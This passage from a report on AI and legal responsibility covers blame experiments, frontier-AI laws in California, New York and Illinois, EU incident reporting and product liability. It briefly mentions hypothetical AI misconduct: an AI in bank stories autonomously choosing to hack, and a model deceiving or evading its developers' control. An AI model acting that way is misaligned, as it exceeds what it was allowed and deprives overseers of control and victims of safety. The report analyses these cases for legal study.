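Carro and Lagnado think perceived autonomy explains much of what remains. A person who receives a criminal order can refuse it, while people may assume an AI has to obey. But if so, participants should have judged an AI that chose its own goal to be more of a cause than one that chose only the means, and they didn't.

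Foreseeability is hard to separate from the other judgments because its ratings mostly rose and fell with those for cause. Participants gave all their ratings in one sitting, and someone who had just called the AI the cause may have been inclined to say that it could have foreseen the loss. However, participants thought the developer that ignored its own test results was better able than Henry to foresee the loss (81 against 71) but less to blame (78 against 88).

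The psychologist Mark Alicke combines several of these ideas in his "culpable control" model, in which people consider whether someone acted freely, how directly the act led to the harm, and whether the person wanted and expected it. The model fits the bank stories well, but because it includes three kinds of control, it could have fitted many other results too.

### An assistant that only informs the driver

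The bank stories all involve a crime, but *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) used an ordinary traffic accident. Its 746 participants read about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while a car with priority approaches from the right. When switched on, an AI assistant gives the driver information by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, but the driver controls the car. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the AI were each responsible, from −100 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement).

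When the cars crashed, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant was on than if it was off, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the assistant 68 points below the driver. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference to the ratings. Participants divided responsibility this way even though most of them described the assistant as a tool.

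In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues replaced the assistant with a device that had no AI. Switching it on did not raise its responsibility rating, so people seem to give an AI a share of responsibility that they don't give a plain device. The evidence that an AI reduces the driver's responsibility more than a plain device does is weaker. The driver's rating also fell by 17 points with the plain device, though that drop was not significant in the main statistical model.

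People gave the AI far more credit than blame. Its rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when he didn't, while the driver's rating barely changed. If users credit an assistant with good outcomes and attribute bad ones to the driver, they could overestimate its reliability even without seeing any advertising.

### When the driver and the car both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, studied cars in which one driver is in charge and a second can step in. Either driver could be a person or a machine, and in the main experiments the car always killed a pedestrian. In stories where the second driver wrongly swerved off a safe course, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine.

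In other stories, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. People rated the human 17 points higher than the machine in one experiment and 13 points higher in another. A machine in charge of the car scored 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a person, although it did the same thing in both cases. Where the machine's rating covered both the car and its maker, the lower score applied to the company too. Participants considered people and machines equally competent, so doubts about the machine's ability don't explain the gap. The effect disappeared in a third experiment, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

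*Benavides v. Tesla* had the same structure, and the jury gave McGee two-thirds of the fault, as we would expect from these experiments. But he was speeding and had dropped his phone, which could justify a large share regardless of what the jurors thought of machines.

### Following advice from an AI or from a person

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested advice directly, with real money. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or a person to take one of the two options. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice, and every point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

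They spent an average of 5.4 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice and 4.3 points, about a fifth less, when the decision-maker had followed selfish advice. The reduction was the same for AI and human advice. The evaluators considered people more responsible after following an AI than after following a person, but didn't punish them more. Like Henry, these decision-makers knew what they were doing, so the experiment can't show how people judge someone whom an AI has misled.

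*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) studied a situation closer to mistaken advice. Each of its 300 participants read one of three accounts of a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating information. On a 7-point scale, they rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.6 when an AI had only searched documents, 4.4 when it had made a recommendation that the reviewer could check and reject, and 3.9 when it had done most of the analysis. Their ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 2.0 to 3.2 to 4.8. The reviewer also had less authority and fewer chances to step in as the AI did more, so the AI's role alone may not explain the drop in the reviewer's ratings. It is also reasonable to hold people less responsible when they have less control.

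Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, report what looks like the opposite result. In four experiments on mistakes by bank lending teams, people assigned a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. This held even when participants imagined being that team member. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human teammate, which seemed to explain the difference in the study that tested this. The researchers did not preregister the experiments.

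These findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. Having an AI adviser reduces the responsibility people assign to someone who would otherwise have decided alone, but perhaps by less than having a human colleague would. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* also reports that people held the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. That is fair when the supervisor can catch the AI's mistakes, but people could judge an officer who has only a minute to approve each target the same way.

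### From short stories to a real catastrophe

The bank stories give participants facts that a real inquiry would have to establish. Participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and chose the hacking "autonomously", which nearly tells them whom to name as the cause. At Minab, it is still unclear whether Maven selected the site or displayed an old plan. People who read conflicting reports might rely more on their existing opinions of AI or of the army.

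Participants in the bank experiments also didn't have to pick a single cause. They rated each party separately and could have given everyone 100. An average of 80 for the AI and 42 for Henry suggests that most people would name the AI, but it doesn't show how many would. The participants answered alone after reading a short text, as the mock jurors in the radiology study did.

The harms were also small compared with a catastrophe. The bank stories involve only money, and the cars in the main driving experiments kill one pedestrian. After a disaster like Minab, people might look harder for a human scapegoat, or they might blame the AI or the institution behind it because no one person's mistake seems big enough to explain what happened. These experiments don't show which is more likely.

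None of the experiments varied what the maker had promised, which is the biggest gap in the evidence on reliability claims. Researchers could fill it fairly cheaply with the flood story. Some participants would read that the vendor advertised the adviser as "99.9% reliable", some that it had disclosed the errors in heavy storms, and some nothing about accuracy. If the advertisement moved blame from the operator to the vendor but left the ratings of cause unchanged, it would serve mainly as an excuse for the operator. If it also raised the vendor's rating as a cause, people would be treating the claim itself as a partial cause of the flood.

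### Should the law follow these judgments?

American lawyers have long disagreed about how far legal causation is a matter of common sense, and Knobe and Shapiro describe the two sides in *Proximate Cause Explained*. Formalists think that "proximate cause" means what people ordinarily mean by a cause, so a court can find it by looking at the facts. Realists think that calling something a proximate cause is a disguised judgment about who ought to be responsible. The experiments give the realists some support, since people who considered Henry and the AI equally necessary still called Henry more of a cause.

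There is a good case for letting ordinary judgment guide the law anyway. Jurors will use it whatever the textbooks recommend, and people are more likely to accept verdicts that make sense to them. Ordinary judgment is also often sensible. Participants considered who intended harm and who had a choice, and they did not overlook a careless developer just because it was far from the loss.

The case for correcting these judgments is that they also respond to things that shouldn't matter. A machine should not get less blame for the same mistake because a person made one too. Awad and colleagues argue that if juries set the standards for shared-control cars, carmakers may face too little pressure to fix the cars, so national safety rules may be needed. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people may also excuse their own part in a harm by saying "the system decided".

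Blaming the AI can leave a victim worse off. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 American mock jurors stories about harm from generative AI, including a fake kidnapping and a loss of business data. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, 71 moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the company that had deployed the system. Scaling up everyone else's share in proportion could also have this effect, but 26 verdicts shifted more to the victim or the user than scaling would.

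One juror at first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, the juror raised the victim's share to 25%, although the victim's conduct had not changed, and lowered the company's to 30%. If the loss were $100,000 and the law deducted the victim's share, the victim would receive at most $75,000. If the company had absorbed the AI's 15% instead, the victim would have been due $90,000.

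Ordinary people therefore seem better at identifying which facts matter than at dividing fault into percentages. Before asking jurors for percentages, a court could ask them what each party knew, what it could have prevented and whether it took reasonable care. The court could also tell them at the start that the AI cannot be assigned a share of fault, so that they never have to reassign one.

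## How laws define a catastrophe caused by AI

A company that has to plan for or report disasters caused by AI needs a written definition of such a disaster, whereas jurors can use common sense. California, New York and Illinois have adopted almost identical definitions in their laws on frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI models. None of the three covers cases where a person follows mistaken advice from an AI, however many people die. The European Union's definition does, but a single death is enough to meet it, and the main duty to report under it doesn't begin until December 2027.

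### California's definition

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". In the copy kept by an online archive of AI legislation, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the definition has five parts:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
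- More than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

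A frontier model is one that can do many different tasks and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. If such a risk causes harm, the developer must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition therefore determines what companies must plan for and report, but does not directly determine who compensates the victims.

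SB 53's causal wording is fairly broad. The law doesn't define "materially contribute", but lawyers normally use the phrase for a factor that added meaningfully to a harm, even if it wasn't the only or main cause. If two independent advisers both recommend shutting the gates, neither recommendation is a but-for cause of the flood, but each could be a material contribution. However, the contribution must come from the developer's work on the model or its release. The definition doesn't list advertising, so a misleading brochure would matter only if a court treated it as part of the release.

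The words "single incident" could exclude deaths that have the same cause but happen in different places. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and set the threshold at more than 100 people. Suppose a software update makes an AI misstate the dose of a drug, and one patient dies at each of 150 hospitals. "Course of conduct" might well have covered those deaths. Under the final wording, the developer could argue that they were 150 separate incidents.

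### Does mistaken advice fit?

Suppose the flood adviser runs on a frontier model and the flood kills 200 people. The death toll meets the law's threshold, and the developer's release of the model plausibly contributed materially to the deaths. The remaining requirement is that the model did one of the acts the law lists.

The weapons clause covers advice. A model that helps someone make a nerve agent usually does so by telling a person what to do, so California's lawmakers accepted that an AI can contribute to a catastrophe through a human's decision. But the clause is limited to weapons, and "expert-level assistance" suggests good advice rather than wrong advice. If a model wrongly tells a vaccine laboratory that a damaged filter is safe and a virus escapes, or a nuclear plant operator follows bad advice and causes a meltdown, the clause doesn't apply because no weapon is involved.

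The clause on unsupervised crimes fits even less well. The dam operator read the recommendation and decided to follow it, which is a kind of human oversight. That oversight arguably wasn't "meaningful", a word SB 53 doesn't define, if she had to approve a recommendation every few seconds. But the advice would also have to amount to one of the listed crimes, and a human engineer who gave the same advice in good faith would have been careless at worst. Murder is on the list, but it generally requires an intent to kill or a conscious disregard for life. Carelessness that kills can be manslaughter, which is not on the list.

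The remaining possibility is that the model evaded control. An AI adviser that tries to answer its user's question and gets it wrong hasn't evaded anyone's control. The result might be different if the model recommended shut gates to deceive the people in charge of it. The same recommendation could therefore count or not count depending on why the model made it, and investigators would need good evidence about the model to tell an error from a deception.

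The definition therefore excludes ordinary mistakes, which also limits which reliability claims SB 53 covers. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could break that rule by falsely saying its model couldn't help anyone build a nerve agent, but would not break it by falsely calling its flood advice "99.9% reliable", because bad flood advice isn't a catastrophic risk under the law's definition. Only general law on deceptive advertising would apply to the flood claim, as it did to Workado.

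### Public information and combined software

SB 53 excludes harm from information that the public could already get "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model. This resembles the but-for test, because a model that repeats public information may have made no difference. But the exclusion and the test can give different results, because a user might never have found the public information without the model, in which case the model did make a difference.

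SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, had a narrower exclusion, which covered only information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get elsewhere. A blog post, *My takes on SB 1047*, pointed out that a developer could still be answerable for public information too obscure for an ordinary person to find. SB 53 has no ordinary-person test, but instructions that a model pieces together from forty scientific papers might still fall outside its exclusion, since nobody had published them in a similar form. The exclusion would rarely matter for mistaken advice, because a recommendation about one dam on one night isn't available anywhere else.

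Another exclusion covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The main definition has a similar test, but applies it to the developer's activities rather than to the model itself. The exclusion protects a developer whose model was one component of a larger system that failed for other reasons.

### Minab under SB 53

SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The law had been in force for two months when American missiles hit the school in Minab, so the strike is a useful test case for the whole definition.

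| Requirement | Facts from public accounts | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than 150 killed | Yes |
| Single incident | One attack on one site | Yes |
| A frontier model took part | Maven reportedly listed the site; Claude's part is unclear | Unknown |
| Material contribution | Depends on who first chose the site, and how | Unknown |
| Help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Conventional missiles | No |
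| Unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime | Staff reportedly trusted an outdated record, and a person approved the target | Almost certainly not |
| Evading control | No reports of this | No |
| Outside the federal exclusion | The US and UN investigators disagree | Disputed |

Maven is a platform made of many programs. Software that picks out trucks in drone footage isn't built for a wide range of tasks, and retrieving an old database entry doesn't require an AI model. Claude is general-purpose and may well exceed the computing threshold, but if it only summarized a file about a target that others had already chosen, the exclusion for combined software would probably apply.

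The federal exclusion depends on the word "lawful", and SB 53 doesn't specify which law counts or who decides. If international law counts, a California state official would have to decide whether the UN mission was right about a war crime before deciding whether a software company should have filed a report. An official seems unlikely to do that. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

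But the strike fails the requirement about the model's conduct however that dispute is resolved, and new evidence about Maven is unlikely to change this. If the Pentagon's records showed that a frontier model had chosen the school by itself from an outdated entry, and that the officer had ten seconds to approve it, the model's contribution would be beyond doubt and his oversight would arguably not have been meaningful. The deaths would still not count, because a human analyst who made the same honest mistake would not have committed murder.

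### What the vetoed bill would have counted

According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill used the term "critical harm" for certain harms "caused or materially enabled" by a large model. "Enabled" fits cases in which a person acts and the model makes the act possible. The clause on cyberattacks covered both a model that carried out an attack and a model that gave precise instructions for one.

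The bill also covered a wider range of AI conduct than SB 53 does. It applied to AI acting with "limited" human oversight, while SB 53 requires that there be no meaningful oversight. It included any crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so an error bad enough to count as a grossly negligent killing could have qualified. It ended with a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. A flood that killed 200 people because an operator followed a model's advice might have fit that catch-all, although the developer would have argued that a flood is not comparable to a bioweapon or an attack on the power grid.

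The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that people could reliably trace a model's actions, and any critical harm resulting from them, back to the model. The dispute over whether Maven selected the school or displayed an old plan shows why such tracing matters for establishing causation. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He added that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. A flood adviser could be such a model, since a company could train one with a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations and sell it to every dam in the state. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the same computing threshold, so it doesn't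 cover a small adviser either.

### New York's rule on intervening humans

New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Its first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), borrowed "caused or materially enabled" from SB 1047 and set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. It also had an explicit rule on intervening acts. If a human actor inflicted the harm, it would count as a result of the developer's activities only under these conditions:

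- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about.
- The human's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.
- A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The dam operator's decision would probably meet all of these conditions. The advice was a substantial factor, the vendor expected customers to follow it, and better testing in storms could have prevented the error. The flood still would not have qualified, because the 2025 version covered only weapons and crimes that an AI commits with no meaningful human intervention.

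The rule would have mattered more for deliberate misuse. Suppose a hundred million people use a model and one in ten million would try to build a weapon with its help. Any particular user is extremely unlikely to try, but the developer should expect about ten attempts. A developer would point to the low probability for each user and the state to the expected total, and "probable consequence" doesn't settle which is right. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* cites this phrase as a reason that the New York standard is narrower than California's.

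The rule never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she had proposed California's text almost word for word, and legislators got a few stronger measures restored through negotiation. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

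The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk as California does, including the three exclusions. It lowers the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It drops the rule on intervening humans but keeps a provision that a large developer may argue that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible for a harm. This provision gives the developer no defense that it wouldn't otherwise have, and it leaves open what a court should do when both the developer and another person contributed to the harm.

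Without the old rule, a user's deliberate choice no longer automatically excludes a harm from New York's definition. That makes sense for the weapons clause, which would be almost useless if the weapon builder's choice always broke the chain of causation. The change makes no difference to mistaken advice, which the definition excludes for other reasons. The result for Minab would be the same in New York as in California.

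### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same thresholds, kinds of conduct and exclusions as California's law, and it has no rule on intervening humans. It therefore treats the dam and Minab as California's law does.

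Illinois adds an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with its duties, which include publishing and following a plan for catastrophic risks. Because those risks exclude mistaken advice, a developer could pass every audit without measuring how often its model gives dangerous advice in a storm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since developers release the same models everywhere. Safety plans across the country are therefore likely to omit the risks that the shared definition excludes.

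### The European Union's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act does not define a catastrophe caused by AI. Its nearest term is "serious incident", an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to harms such as the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems will have to report such incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone died.

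The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains what "indirectly" means. The AI's error is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The Commission applies this but-for test to errors that do harm only through a person's decision. In one of its examples, an AI misreads a medical image, a physician relies on the analysis and makes a wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. In another, an AI wrongly classes a patient as low risk and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot.

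The words "in its concrete form" help in some cases where the but-for test usually fails. If the dam operator, without the advice, would have kept the gates shut an hour longer, the town would still have flooded, but in a different flood. The advice could then be a cause of the flood that happened. The wording doesn't help when two independent advisers give identical advice at the same moment. California's phrase "materially contribute" works better in that case.

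The guidance also requires that the AI system was in use for its intended purpose or a reasonably foreseeable misuse, and that the incident was not due to wrong and unexpected use or "unexpected errors" by users. A provider could not plausibly argue that a doctor who trusts its product too much has made such an error, because trained doctors repeatedly followed wrong advice in trials, and because the argument would rule out the Commission's own examples. It is less clear whether an operator who ignores a gauge in breach of her manual has made one.

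Under the draft guidance, an AI system malfunctions if it doesn't perform as well as its provider stated in the technical documentation. If the provider claimed 99.9% accuracy in all weather, an adviser that was right 95% of the time in storms would be malfunctioning. Vaguer claims would make a malfunction harder to prove, which gives providers a reason to promise little. The benefit of vagueness is limited, though, because the guidance also lists misclassifications and unexpected behavior as examples of incidents or malfunctions, which providers must report if they lead to one of the serious harms.

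For now the guidance has little practical force. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, still describes it as a draft and gives the new starting dates for the reporting duty as December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The physician examples are also less useful than they seem, because if the AI is itself a medical device, its provider has to report only violations of fundamental rights under this part of the AI Act. Other EU rules cover incidents with medical devices. The AI Act doesn't apply to military systems, so it doesn't cover Minab, although the phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" would fit the reported facts well.

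### The gap for general-purpose models

The AI Act separately requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". But its definition of a serious incident refers to an AI *system*, such as a finished chatbot or flood adviser, not the *model* it runs on. *AI Act incident notification* describes this as a contradiction in the law, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the same problem. The Commission's draft guidance doesn't resolve the problem because it doesn't cover general-purpose models.

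A separate reporting template for these models partly fills the gap. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers must describe the chain of events that "directly or indirectly" led to the incident and the outputs that played a part. The Commission states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. If the flood adviser ran on such a model, its developer would probably have to report the flood once it knew of the connection. But the developer may not find out, because the vendor and the dam authority hold most of the evidence.

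Some harms can still fall outside both reporting duties. For example, a chatbot might not be a high-risk system, and its model might be too small to carry systemic risk. If that chatbot told a family that a poisonous mushroom was edible, neither duty would apply, even if the whole family ate it and died.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE as first passed | California, New York and Illinois now | EU serious incident |
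|---|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties" for most harms | 100 or more | More than 50 | One |
| Causal wording | Caused or materially enabled | Caused or materially enabled | Materially contribute | Directly or indirectly leads to |
| Rule on a human in between | None | Yes, with three conditions | None | Excludes unexpected user errors (draft guidance) |
| Mistaken advice that a person follows | Possibly, under the catch-all | No | No | Yes |

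### A forecasting question

Forecasters also need to decide in advance what would count as a catastrophe caused by AI. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus is whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". A global catastrophe here means a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. That would be about 800 million people, or sixteen million times the threshold in SB 53.

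Suppose an early-warning AI mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, a president believes the warning and launches a nuclear attack, and the resulting war kills a billion people. The AI clearly failed, and the war might not have happened otherwise. But the president chose to launch, and Metaculus has a companion question on whether a global catastrophe will be due to nuclear war. It's unclear from the words "due to" whether such a war would count as a catastrophe due to AI, nuclear war or both.

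The choice of definition can change a forecast a great deal. A forecaster might see a 10% chance of a global catastrophe this century, made up of 1% for an AI acting on its own, 2% for people who rely on a mistaken AI, and 7% for everything else. If only an AI acting on its own counts, her probability that AI caused the catastrophe, given that one happens, is 10%. If people relying on a mistaken AI count too, it is 30%. Two forecasters who agree about the risks could therefore publish very different numbers because they use different definitions.

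### How broad should a definition be?

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, had one of the narrowest definitions. It covered devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths that was "directly caused by an AI model" and would have been impossible without it. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that this definition overlooks indirect and contributing causes. For example, AI could set off an arms race that ends in war, or several models that are each safe enough on their own could do great damage together. The flood and Minab are simpler examples of indirect causation, with only one or a few human decisions between the AI's output and the deaths.

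Some of Kasirzadeh's other examples show the opposite danger, that a definition can be too wide. She suggests that a wider definition could include AI's contribution to climate change through its energy use. By that standard, AI would have some part in every heat wave, as would cars, cement and cattle. She acknowledges that predicting such long-term effects is enormously complex, and a regulator could hardly ask a company to report them within 15 days.

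A definition based on the mere use of AI would be worse. Suppose a country has 20 deadly disasters in a year, and people involved in 18 of them used AI. In six of those 18, an AI output was wrong, and in two of those six, someone would have prevented the disaster if the output had been right. The country had 18 AI disasters if we count use, six if we count errors, and two if we count only errors that made a difference. If there are 20 disasters again the next year and everyone now uses AI, the count based on use rises to 20 even if AI has become no more dangerous.

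The but-for test isn't enough by itself, because a correct output can also be a but-for cause of harm. If an AI assistant correctly books someone on a bus that later crashes and kills her, the booking is a but-for cause of her death, but few people would call the crash an AI disaster. EU law excludes most such cases by requiring an incident or malfunction as well as a causal link.

There is a reasonable case for the narrow American definition. These laws impose duties on a handful of companies, and they target dangers that ordinary law is badly prepared to handle, such as engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape control. Courts and safety regulators already deal with bad advice and defective products. A developer can also test whether its model helps people make nerve agents, but it can't foresee every decision that millions of customers will base on the model's answers.

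Official definitions affect what people believe about AI as well as what companies must do. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The summary could list no catastrophes for a year that had several disasters in which people followed wrong advice from a frontier model. Developers could then truthfully advertise that the state had recorded no AI catastrophe, and many customers would take this as evidence that their models' advice is safe to follow.

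The states could fix this without counting every disaster in which someone used AI. They could add a clause to their reporting rules for seriously wrong outputs that a person reasonably relied on, and keep the threshold of more than 50 people and the requirement of a material contribution. The dam flood would then count if the adviser ran on a frontier model. Advice that arrived after the operator had decided would not count, nor would the bus booking. Whether Minab counts would depend on what Maven's records show and how the state reads the federal exclusion. The clause would lead to some reports of disasters in which the AI turns out to have made no difference, so it suits a duty to report better than a rule that penalizes the harm itself.

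## Liability and oversight rules when a human stands between the AI and the harm

The state laws on catastrophic risk do not settle who compensates the victims. In Europe, compensation will increasingly depend on the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly covers software.

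The directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products placed on the market that day under neither the old law nor the new one. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed it to "after 8 December".

Suppose that in 2027 a European hospital buys an AI adviser that recommends doses of a blood thinner. The vendor built it on a general-purpose model from a larger developer and advertises it as "99% accurate". The vendor later installs an update that switches to a newer version of the model, and the adviser stops lowering doses for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors read its recommendations and approve them. By the time a pharmacist notices, twelve patients have died of bleeding. Each family's losses are €500,000, for a total of €6 million.

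### Software is a product, but information is not

The recitals of the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, list AI systems as a kind of software, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. The hospital's AI adviser is therefore a product, and the vendor is its manufacturer. If the underlying model is defective, its developer is liable too, and the families can claim the full amount from either company.

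Information is not a product, and the recitals give the content of e-books as an example. This fits a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a case against the publisher Krone. A column in its Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The American court in the mushroom guidebook case reached a similar result.

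The vendor could argue that a dose on a screen is information too, but that argument seems weak because the fault is in how the adviser calculates each dose from a patient's data. Listing AI systems as products would also achieve little if the law exempted every AI that produces words or numbers. A chatbot that repeats an error from a medical textbook is a harder case, since the same sentence in an e-book would be exempt.

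An adviser that was on the market before December 9, 2026 stays under the old rules, even if it injures someone years later. An update can bring it under the new rules if it counts as a "substantial modification". Where safety rules set no other threshold, that means a change in performance or purpose that makes the product more dangerous and that the maker did not foresee in its original risk assessment. The dosing update might qualify, but most bug fixes would not.

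### What makes an adviser defective

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, so advertising an adviser as 99% accurate can raise the level of safety it must meet. The standard is what the public may expect, so it doesn't matter whether the patients saw the advertisement. In *Benavides*, by contrast, the misrepresentation claim failed because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said.

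Under the European Union's recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so telling doctors to "always verify" would not protect the vendor. They also treat a machine operator's lapse in concentration as foreseeable, and a tired doctor who approves a wrong dose is in a similar position.

But a wrong recommendation does not automatically prove a defect. If an adviser is 99% accurate, the vendor could argue after a single unexplained error that nobody was entitled to expect better. The families have a stronger case because the adviser failed for a whole group of patients whom every hospital treats.

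A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. Copies of the same software version are normally identical, so a family at another hospital could benefit from a defect proven at the first.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The families have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once they show that their claim is plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The vendor may have to compile documents that don't exist yet. The families could ask how the vendor tested the update and what the adviser recommended for each patient. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document.

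The court must also presume certain facts unless the vendor disproves them:

- It presumes a defect if the vendor fails to disclose the required evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- It presumes the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
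- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if they are excessively difficult to prove, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that they are likely.

Bleeding is a typical result of too much blood thinner, so once the families proved the defect, the court would presume that the defect caused the deaths. The families would not have to explain how the model works.

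The vendor's best reply would be that some doctors had chosen the dose before seeing the recommendation. If the vendor's logs recorded two of the twelve doctors doing so, it could rebut the presumption for those two patients and would owe €5 million instead of €6 million.

The directive does not define "likely". According to the recitals, it is meant to be easier to meet than the high degree of probability many European courts demand. In the earlier example where bad advice accounted for 47% of the diagnostic errors, every patient would lose under the usual American standard, but it is unclear whether 47% is enough under the directive.

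### The doctor's mistake does not reduce the vendor's liability

Under the European rule, the manufacturer owes the full amount even when a defect and a third party's act both cause the damage. The hospital and its doctors are third parties here, so the vendor owes the families €6 million even if the doctors were careless. If the vendor bore a third of the fault, it would still have to pay the families everything, and national law would determine whether it could recover €4 million from the hospital. In Florida, Tesla owed only its own third of the compensation. The European rule is better for victims when the other party can't pay.

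The European Union's example of such a third party is someone who exploits a security flaw in a product. If a hacker's deliberate attack doesn't reduce the maker's liability, a doctor's honest trust in the product's advice can hardly do so. The vendor could still argue that the defect did not contribute to the harm, for instance because the doctor never read the recommendation.

An injured person's own fault can reduce their compensation. Suppose someone cooks and eats mushrooms that an app wrongly identified as safe. She may receive less because she didn't check the identification, while a guest who ate the same meal could receive full compensation.

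The directive also allows claims only by people, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of personal data files. The families of people who drowned in the dam flood could claim, but a company that owned a flooded factory could not. The directive also wouldn't cover Jake Moffatt's financial loss or the damage to the Munich publishers' reputation. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defense would probably fail in the hospital case, because a test on patients with weak kidneys would have revealed the problem.

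### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

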